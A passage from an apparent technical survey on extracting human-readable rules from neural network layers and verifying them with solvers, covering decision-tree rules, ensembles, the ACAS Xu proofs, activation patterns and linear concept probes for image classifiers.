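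In part of the replication, Formica and colleagues repeated the digit experiment on LeNet-5, an older architecture, and took the rules only from its two hidden dense layers, which have 120 and 84 neurons, so the rules did not use the class scores. The average precision was again 99.6%, and recall rose to 82%. Boxes can therefore pick out digits before the network computes its final scores. This is still expected of a classifier, because its last hidden layers have to separate the classes for the output layer to tell them apart.

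Recall depended heavily on the particular trained network. When the researchers retrained LeNet-5 seven times on different portions of the data, average test recall ranged from 75% to 85%. For a lymphoma network trained five times, it ranged from 67% to 90%. Precision varied by less than 2.5 points in both cases. A recall figure therefore describes one trained network rather than the concept or the architecture in general.

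### Lines, circles and arbitrary pairs

Of the digit concepts, "line" and "circle" look most like human concepts, but their rules had a test recall of only 29% and 30% in the first digit network. Average recall was 32% for the four unions of digits and 72% for single digits. A rule can reach a recall of about 30% on a union by covering little more than one of its digits. The rule for "9 and 6" starts by requiring a high score for 6, and its recall was 36%, which is less than the half it would get by covering all the sixes and no nines.

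On LeNet-5, a single box did much better, with a recall of 90% for "line". An experiment by Formica and colleagues bears on whether this means the network has a concept of a line, although they draw a different lesson from it. They retrained LeNet-5, extracted rules for all 375 unions of two, three or four digits, and ranked the unions by training recall.

| Union | Test precision | Test recall |
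|---|---|---|
| 0, 6 | 99.4% | 98% |
| 4, 9 | 98.9% | 96% |
| 1, 6 | 99.5% | 94% |
| 1, 4, 7 ("line") | 99.7% | 93% |
| 2, 7 | 99.3% | 93% |
| 6, 9 | 99.2% | 88% |
| 0, 6, 8, 9 ("circle") | 99.1% | 71% |

None of the four unions that the researchers chose for visual similarity made the top ten, but "1 or 6" did. The researchers take this as a sign that the network does not reason as humans do. I think the experiment works better as a control. Ones and sixes share no obvious feature that the other digits lack, yet a box captures "1 or 6" about as well as "line". If a network separates ten digits, boxes can capture many unions of those digits, whether or not the unions are meaningful. A good rule for "1, 4 or 7" is therefore poor evidence that the network detects lines.

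A fairer test would use a property that varies within a class, such as whether a handwritten 7 has a crossbar. The network doesn't need to output this property, and no combination of digit labels is equivalent to it. Shadows and skid marks in the TaxiNet study and parked vehicles in the street scenes are also harder concepts of this kind, and the rules for them have weaker results than the other rules.

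### Joining rules with OR

Low recall was the obvious weakness in all four sets of results. The 2026 ensembles paper tries to raise it by joining several leaves of one tree with OR. Formica and colleagues mostly use the ten leaves with the highest training recall.

| Network | Precision, one rule | Precision, ten rules | Recall, one rule | Recall, ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.7% | 98.8% | 60% | 85% |
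| Lymphoma | 99.6% | 98.9% | 54% | 85% |

(These are test figures. The starting values differ from those in the replication, where the researchers had discarded misclassified training images. Here they kept them.)

Test recall rose by about 26 percentage points for the digits and 31 for lymphoma, while precision fell by less than one point. Recall rose most for the concepts that had been worst affected, such as "line", where it went from 28% to 85%.

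The recalls of leaves from one tree can be added to get their combined recall, because the leaves never overlap and each recall is a fraction of the same images, those with the concept. For leaves from different trees, the sum could be too high, because the same image might fall in more than one of them.

Precision behaves differently because each leaf's precision is the share of its own images that contain the concept. In the ensembles paper's two-leaf example, the larger leaf catches 2,900 images with the concept and 31 without it, a precision of 98.9%. The smaller leaf catches 1,100 with it and 221 without, a precision of 83.3%. The joined rule has a precision of 4,000/4,252, or 94.1%, which is the average of the two weighted by the number of images in each leaf. A leaf with low precision therefore lowers the joined rule's precision only slightly if it is small.

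Although precision on the digits fell by less than one point, the share of firings that were false alarms roughly quadrupled, from 0.3% to 1.2%. For the digit 7, the rule that the method would have picked alone detected 51% of the test sevens with no false alarms. Adding nine more rules raised recall to 82% but lowered precision to 98.1%. All the false alarms therefore came from the added rules, which had a combined precision of about 95%. In a second lymphoma network, where single rules already had a recall of 89%, adding rules lowered the precision for CLL from 99.6% to 93.5%.

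The other drawback is length. For the first digit network, a single rule had about 20 conditions on average, and most of the ten-rule ensembles had fewer than 200. Adding leaves until training recall passed 95% raised the average to 780 conditions, too many for anyone to read. Every leaf in these trees was pure, so an ensemble of all the leaves for a concept would be equivalent to the whole tree, an ordinary decision-tree classifier running on the layer's output.

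The joined region is not always convex, as the pair of boxes for stripes showed, but it sometimes is. For example, joining "N31 ≤ 4 and N45 ≤ 2" with "N31 > 4 and N45 ≤ 2" gives "N45 ≤ 2".

A single slanted halfspace takes many boxes to fill, as the toy network showed, so we can infer little about the shape of a concept's region from the number of leaves. Ensembles can therefore succeed where one box was not enough, even if the concept's region is not scattered or oddly shaped.

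### A rule that does no better than its base rate

CLIP, by far the largest network in this group of studies, classifies an image by choosing the caption that fits best. Gopinath and colleagues gave it 5,173 images of cars and trucks, and it classified 98% of them correctly. They used the 97 images it got wrong and 400 that it got right to extract two rules from the activation vectors of the image encoder's 18th layer, one for correct classification and one for incorrect classification.

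The test counts follow from the published figures. The rule for "correct" had a support of 277 on the training images and a recall of 92.33%, so there were 300 correct training images. The rule for "incorrect" had a support of 21 and a recall of 43.75%, so there were 48 incorrect ones. This leaves 100 correct and 49 incorrect images for testing. On these, the rule for "correct" had a recall of 69.00% and a precision of 66.99%, which means it fired on 103 images, 69 of them correct.

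| Test images | Rule for "correct" fires | Does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP was correct | 69 | 31 | 100 |
| CLIP was incorrect | 34 | 15 | 49 |
| Total | 103 | 46 | 149 |

CLIP got 100 of the 149 test images right, a base rate of 67.1%, so the rule for "correct", with a precision of 67.0%, does no better than firing at random. It fired on 69% of the images that CLIP got right and 69% of those it got wrong, so an engineer can't use it to predict whether CLIP is correct. The rule for "incorrect" is hardly better, because it fired on 11 test images and was right about four of them, or 36%, against a base rate of 33%.

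On test images, the "correct" rule found by Gopinath and colleagues has an F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, of 68%. This is lower than the 80% that a rule firing on every test image would score. Their summary score of 82% is an average of the training and test F1 values. They write that the rules show potential for capturing the logic behind the model's behaviour.

In a second experiment with the same images, the researchers split them into correct cars, incorrect cars, correct trucks and incorrect trucks, and extracted a rule for each group. The rules for correct cars and correct trucks both had a test precision of about 59%, well above their base rate of 34%. But a rule could beat that base rate just by telling cars from trucks. The test set has 50 correct and 21 incorrect cars, so a rule that recognised every car and ignored correctness would have a precision of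 50/71, or 70%. The corresponding figure for trucks is 64%. Both extracted rules fall short of these figures, so neither result is evidence that the rules detect correct classifications.

### Why perfect rules can be worthless

The CLIP rule had no exceptions among the 277 training images it covered, but it was useless on new images. This happens easily when a layer has far more neurons than there are training images.

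Suppose that every neuron were on or off at random with equal probability. The chance that a given neuron matched the yes/no labels of 18 images would be 1 in 2^18, or 1 in 262,144. A layer as wide as CLIP's has 263,168 neurons, so on average about one of them would match all 18 labels by luck. A search through the layer would find that neuron, and the resulting rule would have perfect precision and recall on those images but do no better than chance on new ones.

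The CLIP training set had 348 images, which is too many for one random neuron to sort completely. A pure leaf doesn't need that, however. Take a neuron whose values have nothing to do with CLIP's errors, and rank the training images by its value. The chance that the six lowest all belong to the 48 misclassified images is

48/348 × 47/347 × 46/346 × 45/345 × 44/344 × 43/343,

or about 5 in a million. The six highest have the same chance, so the layer offers more than 526,000 opportunities, and luck alone should produce two or three thresholds that cut off six errors with no exceptions. In a layer of ten neurons, there would be only 20 opportunities, and the expected number of thresholds that cut off even two errors is below one. The tree then searches all 263,168 neurons again at its next node, and at the one after that, so it can stack one accident on another.

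The resulting conditions are true of the training images but do not generalize. On new images, such a rule fires regardless of the label, so its precision falls to the base rate, as in the CLIP table.

The ratio of neurons to training images differs enormously between the studies. The CLIP experiment had about 760 neurons for every training image, and the street scenes had about 400. The digits had at least 450 images for every neuron, even in the widest layer. A box defined by a few dozen conditions that stays pure across thousands of digits is hard to get by chance, which helps explain why precision held up so well on the digits.

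A rule can still be good when the ratio is bad. The street-scene rules came from a layer three times as wide as CLIP's and still beat their average base rate by 24 points, presumably because some of those neurons responded to vehicles and pedestrians. But with so many neurons to choose from, the tree would have returned pure leaves even if none had, so the rules had to be checked on the 2,000 held-out images.

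## Can a rule be proved for every input?

A solver can sometimes prove that a rule holds for every input, but only if the postcondition is something the network itself computes, such as its predicted class. Testing the rule on held-out images can reveal exceptions but can't prove that there are none.

### How a solver checks a rule

The solver searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the precondition and violates the postcondition. If it finds one (the result "SAT", for satisfiable), the rule is false. If it shows that none exists ("UNSAT"), the rule holds for every input, and the completed search is the proof. If the solver runs out of time first, the rule is neither proved nor disproved.

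A solver cannot try every input one by one, so it reasons about whole regions. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, branch and bound. The solver first computes lower and upper bounds for each neuron, which often show that a neuron is always on or always off in the region. If a neuron could be either, the solver splits the problem into two branches, one with the neuron on and one with it off, and continues in both. Once every neuron in a branch is fixed as on or off, the network is linear there, and the solver can search for a counterexample by solving linear inequalities.

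The toy network's false rule "N12 off implies class 1" takes a single split. The solver looks for an input with x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which turns N12 off, and y1 ≤ y2, which denies class 1 the win. N11 could be on or off:

- If N11 is on, N21 receives 0.5·N11, which is positive, and N22 receives a negative sum. Class 1 wins, so this branch has no counterexample.
- If N11 is off, every neuron is off and the scores tie at zero. Any input in this branch is a counterexample, for example (−2, −2).

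Adding "N11 on" to the rule removes the second branch. The first has no counterexample, so the longer rule is true.

An extra on/off condition therefore shrinks the region and also makes the solver's work easier. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) pass such conditions to Marabou, a widely used solver. If a condition requires a neuron to be on, they replace its ReLU with an equation that sets the output equal to the input, and they require the input to be non-negative. The solver then never has to split on that neuron.

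With k undecided neurons, there can be 2^k branches. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that checking a rule for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but no known algorithm can quickly confirm in every case that none exists. Checking can be slow even for small networks. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), Marabou took an average of 314 seconds per image to check whether small changes could alter the digit predicted by a network with two convolutional and two linear layers.

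### What happens after a counterexample

In their 2019 paper, Gopinath and colleagues used Reluplex, an earlier solver by some of the researchers who built Marabou. When the solver found a counterexample, they first added to the rule the statuses that all the supporting inputs shared, as in the toy example, which loses no support in the dataset. If the proof still failed, they took one supporting input and fixed every neuron in the layer to its status for that input, which can lose nearly all the support. If that failed too, they discarded the rule.

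As an alternative, they mention adding the counterexample to the data and growing the tree again. This works on the first attempt in the toy network. With (−2, −2) in the data, splitting on N12 leaves an average impurity of 0.44 and splitting on N11 leaves 0.25, so the tree now tests N11 first and arrives at the true rule. A large network, however, may need many rounds, each with its own solver calls.

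### The ACAS Xu proofs

The main test of these proofs was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. The system uses data such as the distance, direction and speed of a nearby aircraft to choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. It has 45 networks. Gopinath and colleagues used 384,221 inputs with known labels to analyse one of them, which has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each.

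One fifth-layer pattern for "clear of conflict" covered 109,417 inputs, or 28% of the data. After two refinement steps, Reluplex proved a strengthened version within five minutes.

The figure of 109,417 is for the pattern taken from the tree, before it was strengthened. Gopinath and colleagues do not report the support of the strengthened pattern, and their second refinement step can reduce support drastically. However, they later proved that the strengthened pattern holds throughout a large region of input space containing at least 195 of their inputs, so it is not limited to the surroundings of one example.

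They also divided the original pattern into closed patterns, whose regions are convex in input space. They proved 3,600 of these at about a minute each, or about 60 hours of solver time. Together, the proved patterns covered only 5,532 inputs, which is 5% of the original pattern's support and an average of 1.5 inputs per region.

People can, however, read the small regions. Gopinath and colleagues used linear programming to fit a box inside each region, giving a range for each of the network's inputs. In one box, the other aircraft is stationary and between 29,938 and 60,760 distance units away, at an angle of about 150 to 162 degrees from the drone's heading, while the drone flies at a speed of 889 to 1,200. The advisory in this box is always "clear of conflict", which makes sense because the drone is flying away from an aircraft behind it.

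### Splitting a proof at a layer

Engineers usually start with a requirement of the form "A implies B", where A is a region of input space and B is the advisory the network should give there. A layer pattern σ can split the proof in two. The solver proves that every input in A satisfies σ, and separately that σ implies B. The first proof involves only the network up to σ's layer, and the second can be reused for any other requirement with the same B.

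Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three requirements, all with "clear of conflict" as B. In Property 1, the other aircraft is far away and very slow, and the drone is fast. In Properties 2 and 3, the other aircraft is closer and heading in roughly the opposite direction. The same fifth-layer pattern was the best choice for all three.

| Requirement | Direct proof | Inputs in A that satisfy the pattern | Proof using the pattern |
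|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | 31 minutes | 195 of 195 | 5 + 2 minutes |
| Property 2 | unfinished after 12 hours | 5,276 of 7,618 | 1 hour, then up to 2 h 10 min |
| Property 3 | 5 hours | 256 of 441 | 6 minutes, then up to 1 h 30 min |

In the clearest case, Property 1, proving that the pattern implies "clear of conflict" took five minutes, and proving that the whole region satisfies the pattern took two. The first proof required fixing 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, so the result, though a valid lemma, is hardly a compact explanation of why the network outputs "clear of conflict".

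For the other two properties, the pattern covered only 69% and 58% of the inputs in A, so the clean split was impossible. The researchers instead collected each covered input's on/off statuses up to the fifth layer and checked the resulting closed patterns in parallel. They then divided the rest of A into pieces and checked those in parallel too. The second time in the last column is for the slowest single job, so the table compares waiting times, not total computation. For Property 2, this approach produced an answer, which the direct attempt had failed to do.

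### What the MNIST proof covers

Prophecy's *Prove* command, which uses the Marabou solver, checks a rule for only a limited set of inputs. Gopinath and colleagues take the training images that support the rule and record the minimum and maximum of every pixel and of every neuron in the rule's layer. They give the solver these ranges instead of the rule's own conditions. The ranges define one box in input space and another in latent space, and the solver considers only images that lie in the first box and whose activation vectors lie in the second.

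For the digit 5, the command runs nine checks, one for each other digit, to see whether any image inside both boxes can give that digit a higher score than 5. The researchers built the boxes from 4,332 supporting images. Marabou ruled out all nine cases in 15 seconds, which proves that no other digit outscores 5 for any image inside both boxes.

A new image can satisfy every condition of the rule and still be outside the box that the theorem covers. For instance, if a corner pixel is black in all the supporting images, its minimum and maximum are both zero, so any new image in which that pixel is grey is outside the box.

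The rule for 5 also places its conditions on the ten class scores. The rest of the network affects the proof only by determining which combinations of scores an image can produce, so the theorem explains little about how the network recognises a 5.

Marabou only partly proved the example rule for 2, which uses on/off conditions in the preceding layer. It ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole process took 20 minutes.

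When a query fails or times out, Prophecy shrinks the region and tries again. The second attempt fixes the layer's activation vector to that of one supporting image, and the third fixes the pixels as well. Gopinath and colleagues note that the third attempt must succeed, because it only rechecks the network's classification of a known image. In a feedforward network, the second attempt must succeed too, because the later layers compute the scores from the activation vector alone. Only a proof in the first attempt, like the one for 5, covers more than a single activation vector.

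### Why a solver cannot check "a shadow is present"

All these proofs have the network's output as their postcondition. The opposite of "the network outputs 5" is easy to write as a formula, because it means that some other digit scores at least as high as 5. Nobody has a formula for shadows or stripes. Geng and colleagues remark that writing one by hand is no easier than programming a solution to the recognition problem directly, and engineers train networks because that is difficult. A solver therefore cannot prove that the TaxiNet shadow rule, which did well in tests, holds for every input.

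A second problem with proving a rule for every input is that nearly all possible arrays of pixels are noise. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) found that attempts at a proof over all possible images always produced counterexamples that experts rejected, such as images without any texture. A formula for shadows would not solve this, because researchers would also need a formula for realistic images, which they don't have either.

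Researchers have made progress despite this, mostly by replacing the concept with a formal stand-in that the solver can handle. The resulting theorem is relevant to the concept only to the extent that the stand-in represents it accurately.

### A learned detector as an assumption

Cheng and colleagues studied an Audi network that computes the next point a car should steer towards from images of the road. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left". The concept, a road bending to the right, is in the precondition, and the postcondition concerns the network's output.

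A small classifier was trained on human-labelled images to recognise "road bends right" from the activation vectors of a layer near the output. The solver then searched for an activation vector that the classifier labels "road bends right" but for which the network steers far left. It had to analyse only the classifier and the last few layers of the network, since both take the same vector as input.

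The search covered only a convex region around the vectors of the training images, to exclude unrealistic vectors. A box, which limits each neuron separately, was often too loose, so in some cases the region was also bounded by the minimum and maximum difference between neighbouring neurons, which adds slanted boundaries. The proof assumes that the car will never produce a vector outside this region, and a monitor in the car raises a warning if it does.

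The other assumption is that the classifier is correct. If it reports a right bend where there is none, the proof only covers an extra image, but if it misses a real one, the proof doesn't apply to that image. Cheng and colleagues call the probability of a missed concept γ and claim a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided the network also behaves safely on the training images the classifier misses.

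This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because γ is a share of all images, not just those with the concept. It equals the concept's base rate multiplied by one minus the classifier's recall. If 10% of images show a right bend and the classifier finds 80% of them, γ is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. The guarantee is then 98%, but the proof doesn't cover one in five right bends. For a rare concept, even a classifier that missed almost every example would give a guarantee close to 100%.

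With these assumptions, the researchers proved that the network never outputs a suggestion to steer far left on a right bend. They could not prove that it never outputs a suggestion to go straight, and they suspect the reason is a flaw in the network itself. For some other concepts, they could not attempt a proof. A classifier for vehicles in the neighbouring lanes was about as accurate as random guessing, and the researchers think the late layers had discarded this information because the output did not depend on it.

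### Activation patterns as specifications

Most work on verifying image classifiers avoids the definition problem by proving claims about small regions around individual images, typically that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than some small amount. Geng and colleagues found that these regions are far too small to contain new data. A 2021 competition for verification tools allowed changes of at most 0.05, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, but any two MNIST images of the same digit differ by much more than that in at least one pixel. Such regions around the training images contained none of the test images.

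They proposed using a *neural activation pattern* for each class as the specification instead. This is a decision pattern that can draw on neurons from every hidden layer. For the digit 1, it marks a neuron as on if the neuron is on for at least a share δ of the training images of 1, and as off if it is off for at least that share. All other neurons are free. Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, which makes the region smaller:

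| δ | Test images of 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 |
| 0.99 | 959 |
| 0.95 | 456 |
| 0.90 | 126 |

With δ at 1, the pattern covers 99% of the test images of 1, but Marabou disproved the implication by finding inputs that follow the pattern and that the network classifies as 0, 2, 8 or 9. With δ at 0.99, the pattern covers 84% of the test images of 1, and Marabou proved that the network outputs 1 for every input in the input space that follows it. This result is much stronger than the one for Prophecy's digit 5 because it covers all such inputs without needing bounding boxes.

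However, the patterns are very large. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a digit network with 1,024 hidden neurons. They shortened the patterns by removing one neuron at a time, as long as Marabou could still complete the proof.

| Digit | Neurons in pattern, before | After | Test images covered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 72% | 99% |
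| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70% | 99% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75% | 97% |

The proofs now cover nearly all the test images of these digits, but a rule with almost 500 conditions can't explain anything to a person. The method also needs one solver call for each neuron in the original pattern. The researchers could only estimate, not prove, the patterns for VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 neurons in the layers they studied. Solvers have improved since then. Davis and colleagues use activation patterns as one of their benchmarks, and their method of choosing which neuron to split on solves up to 57% more problems across the benchmarks they tried.

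Geng and colleagues describe the pattern for 1 as a reasonable "machine-checkable definition" of that digit, but it would be more accurate to call it a sufficient condition for the network to output 1. A badly written 7 that the network classifies as a 1 may follow the pattern, and the theorem would still be true. The postcondition is the predicted class, as in the ACAS Xu proofs, so activation patterns do not help with concepts such as shadows or stripes.

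### Comparing concepts in CLIP's latent space

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, put human concepts in the postcondition. They checked whether the image classifier ResNet18 satisfied statements such as "if the network predicts truck, then wheels are more strongly present than ears", using CLIP to define "wheels" and "ears".

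CLIP turns both images and captions into vectors in a shared space. The researchers averaged the vectors of several captions about wheels to get a direction for "wheels", and did the same for 17 other concepts. They then fitted a map from ResNet18's latent space to CLIP's. The map turns an activation vector w into M·w + d, where M is a matrix and d is a vector. The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between the mapped vector and the concept's direction.

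Cosines are not linear, but a comparison of two of them can be. Let u1 and u2 be the directions for wheels and ears, each scaled to length 1. Both cosines divide by the length of the mapped vector, so this length cancels, and "wheels are stronger than ears" becomes

(u1 − u2)·(M·w + d) > 0.

This is a halfspace in ResNet18's latent space. The region where the prediction is "truck" is an intersection of nine halfspaces, one for each other class. A counterexample is therefore a point that satisfies a set of linear inequalities, and the solver never has to split on a ReLU. Each check took at most a few seconds.

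The proofs still mostly failed. Mangal and colleagues first limited the search to a box around the activation vectors of all the images that the network classified as trucks, then to a box around only the correctly classified ones. Both boxes contained violations, even though the team had selected comparisons that held for more than 95% of the training images. The violations became smaller when the team used Gopinath and colleagues' decision-tree method to divide the trucks into 11 groups, each with its own box. Two of these boxes had no violations, but each contained only one activation vector. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, and attribute many of the violations to noise, meaning points in the boxes that do not correspond to real images.

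Any proof would also depend on CLIP and on the fitted map. The map accounts for about 79% of the variance in CLIP's vectors on test images, so a theorem about "wheels" would be about an approximation of how CLIP represents wheels. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, add that CLIP may confuse words for similar shapes, such as "circle" and "octagon", and that simple visual concepts may be clearer in earlier layers than in the one layer this method uses.

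Dankworth and colleagues search for violations of a rule instead of trying to prove it. They train a linear probe for each concept, a small classifier whose "yes" region is a halfspace of some layer's latent space, and combine the probes into rules such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". They then look for a small change to an image that makes the network break the rule. Retraining on the altered images removed unwanted associations better than retraining on ordinary adversarial examples, which target only the predicted class. A violation does not show whether the network or a probe is wrong. The network may have failed to recognise a stop sign, or the probe for "octagonal" may have fired on something that is not an octagon.

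## Is a single halfspace enough to detect a concept?

The rules so far had between two and several hundred conditions. A halfspace has only one condition, w·a + b > 0, although it may involve every neuron in the layer. Researchers usually find the halfspace by training a linear probe on activation vectors labelled by whether the concept is present.

### From examples to a direction

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version. A user collects images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. The network turns both sets into activation vectors at some layer, and a linear classifier learns to tell them apart. In some of the experiments, 30 concept images were enough.

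The classifier's boundary is the set of points a where w·a + b = 0. If a and a′ both lie on it, then w·a and w·a′ both equal −b, so w·(a − a′) = 0. This makes w perpendicular to the boundary, and it points to the concept's side because w·a grows in that direction. Kim and colleagues call w the *concept activation vector*, or CAV.

Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, replace the training with two averages. Let m be the mean of all the activation vectors and m₊ the mean of those with the concept. Then

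w = m₊ − m and b = −w·m,

with w scaled to length 1 before b is computed. If the two groups are equally large, m is halfway between their means, and the boundary cuts the line joining the means in half at a right angle.

This shortcut ignores how the points spread around their means. Fisher's linear discriminant corrects for spread by multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions in which each group varies a lot. If both groups are Gaussian and vary equally in all directions, the two methods give the same direction. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that a linear support vector machine (SVM), the usual choice for CAVs, should also give a similar answer in wide layers. An SVM's boundary depends only on the examples closest to it, and in a layer with far more neurons than examples, these are most of the examples.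 In their tests, the shortcut was 46 times faster on average, and its CAVs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 with those from the SVM.

The shortcut can fail badly, though. In one layer of the image classifier ViT-B/16, the SVM detected a concept with 95% accuracy and the shortcut with 55%, barely better than chance. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that the two means were close together compared with the spread of the groups. If two groups form long, thin clouds lying side by side, a flat boundary fits between them, but the gap between their means is tiny, and chance differences along the length of the clouds can be much larger. The two methods' accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points for only 2.8% of the CAVs, and the shortcut was more accurate in most of those cases.

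### A direction is not yet a rule

Kim and colleagues kept w and dropped b because they wanted to measure how sensitive a class score is to movement along w, which doesn't require a cut-off. Sorting images doesn't require one either. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. The ranking makes sense, but it doesn't determine which pictures, if any, show a CEO.

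A detector also needs a threshold. Suppose a layer has two neurons and a dataset has ten images, five of them striped. The mean activation is (4, 3) for the striped images and (2, 2) for the others, so the mean of all ten is (3, 2.5). The difference-of-means formula gives a w proportional to (2, 1), and the boundary through the overall mean is 2·a1 + a2 = 8.5.

| Image | a1 | a2 | 2·a1 + a2 | Striped |
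|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 15 | yes |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 14 | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 11 | yes |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | no |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 9 | yes |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 8 | no |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 6 | yes |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 | no |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 4 | no |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 | no |

Moving the threshold while keeping w fixed slides the boundary without turning it:

| Rule | Support | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
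| 2·a1 + a2 > 5.5 | 7 | 71% | 100% |
| 2·a1 + a2 > 8.5 | 5 | 80% | 80% |
| 2·a1 + a2 > 10.5 | 3 | 100% | 60% |

Raising the threshold can never increase recall. It usually increases precision, but a threshold of 9.5 would exclude image 5 and keep image 4, so precision would fall to 75% and recall to 60%.

The right threshold also depends on how common the concept is. A probe that fires on 95% of striped images and 5% of the rest has a precision of 95% on a test set that is half striped. If only 1% of images are striped, out of 10,000 images it fires on 95 striped ones and 495 others, so its precision is 16%. Researchers usually train and test probes on balanced sets, so a threshold taken straight from training is likely to be too low for monitoring a rare concept.

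### What a probe's accuracy shows

For probes, as for pure leaves, perfect accuracy on the training images is almost no evidence that a halfspace detects a concept. In a layer with at least 119 neurons, a flat boundary can separate 120 points under any labelling, as long as the points are affinely independent. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained each probe on 120 images in layers with more than 100,000 neurons. Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a CAV. They therefore recompute each CAV, typically 500 times, against different random images, and discard it if the sensitivity scores are inconsistent.

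High accuracy on new images is evidence that a single halfspace can detect a concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested probes for 48 textures, such as "striped" and "polka-dotted", in a late layer of eight image classifiers. The textures came from Broden, a collection of images labelled for visual properties. Average accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%. The networks do not output these textures as classes, so they are harder cases than unions of digits. Accuracy also rose as a ResNet50 network was trained, so the network's learning contributed to the result.

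Part of the accuracy may come from differences between the image collections, however. The texture images came from Broden and the random ones from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so a probe could score well by telling close-ups of textures from ordinary photographs. On findings in chest X-rays, three kinds of linear probe averaged only 71% to 72%, and accuracy fell further when the negatives were X-rays whose reports explicitly ruled the finding out. These results suggest choosing negatives that resemble the positives, as Kim and colleagues' *relative* CAVs do, for example by comparing striped textures with dotted and meshed ones. They don't prove that the texture probes relied on the difference between collections, because medical findings are harder to detect than textures.

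Low accuracy is more ambiguous. Schwalbe uses a probe's performance to estimate how well a layer encodes a concept, and Schmalwasser and colleagues infer from poor separation that the network has not learned the concept well enough. This inference assumes that a network that has learned a concept will put the concept's examples on one side of a single flat boundary.

### Two opposite quadrants

*Concept Activation Regions* challenges the assumption that a single halfspace is enough, using the example of a network that classifies tigers, zebras, lions and cows. The output layer needs flat boundaries between these classes, but training doesn't require a flat boundary between striped and unstriped animals.

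To put numbers on this, suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons that can also be negative, and the classes cluster around these points:

| Class | Centre | Class score | Striped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | a1 + a2 | yes |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | −a1 − a2 | yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | a1 − a2 | no |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | −a1 + a2 | no |

Each class scores highest in exactly one quadrant, so the network can classify every animal correctly. An animal is striped when a1 and a2 have the same sign, so the concept occupies two opposite quadrants in an *exclusive-or* layout.

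No halfspace can detect stripes here. If w·a + b is above zero at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), adding the two inequalities gives 2b > 0. If it is at most zero at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), adding those gives 2b ≤ 0, a contradiction. With four tight clusters of equal size, a halfspace can classify at most three correctly. For example, a1 + a2 > 1 detects the tigers but misses the zebras. This rule is a sufficient condition for stripes, with 100% precision but only 50% recall. The difference-of-means method doesn't find this rule, because the striped and unstriped animals both have a mean of (0, 0), so w is zero.

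A convex region can help if the clusters are tight, because the diagonal strip −1 < a1 − a2 < 1 then contains the tigers and zebras and nothing else. No convex region can do this if the clusters fill their quadrants. The point (3, 1) is then a tiger and (−1, −3) a zebra, and any convex region that contains both also contains their midpoint, (1, −1), which is a lion.

This layout is hypothetical, and it becomes less of a problem for single halfspaces as layers get wider. For example, with a third neuron, the network could put tigers at (1, 1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1, 1), lions at (1, −1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1, −1). The condition a3 > 0 would then detect stripes perfectly.

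### Curved boundaries

*Concept Activation Regions* replaces the flat boundary with one based on closeness to labelled examples. A *kernel* function measures closeness. The experiments mostly use the Gaussian kernel, κ(a, a′) = exp(−γ²d²), where d is the distance between the two points and γ sets how quickly closeness decreases with distance. The *concept density* at a point is its average closeness to the positive examples minus its average closeness to the negative ones. The simplest detector reports the concept wherever the density is above zero.

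With γ = 1 and one example at each of the four centres above, a tiger at (1, 1) has squared distances of 0 and 8 to the striped examples and 4 and 4 to the others. Its density is

(1 + e⁻⁸)/2 − (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁴)/2 ≈ 0.48.

The density at the lion's centre is −0.48. For a general point, the formula gives a positive density exactly where a1 and a2 have the same sign, so the detector recovers both quadrants. This region is not convex, and in general a kernel region can bend or consist of separate pieces. A kernel region depends only on distances, so rotating the layer's axes doesn't change it.

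The detectors in the main experiments were kernel SVMs, which weight their training examples unequally and ignore many of them. The researchers trained each SVM on 200 positive and 200 negative examples and tested it on a balanced set of 100 new ones. They did the same for a linear probe.

| Data | Network | Concepts | Neurons in the last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | small convolutional network | 4, such as "loop" | 5 |
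| Heartbeat recordings | small convolutional network | 4 types of abnormal beat | 32 |
| Bird photographs | Inception-v3 | 112, such as wing colours | 2,048 |

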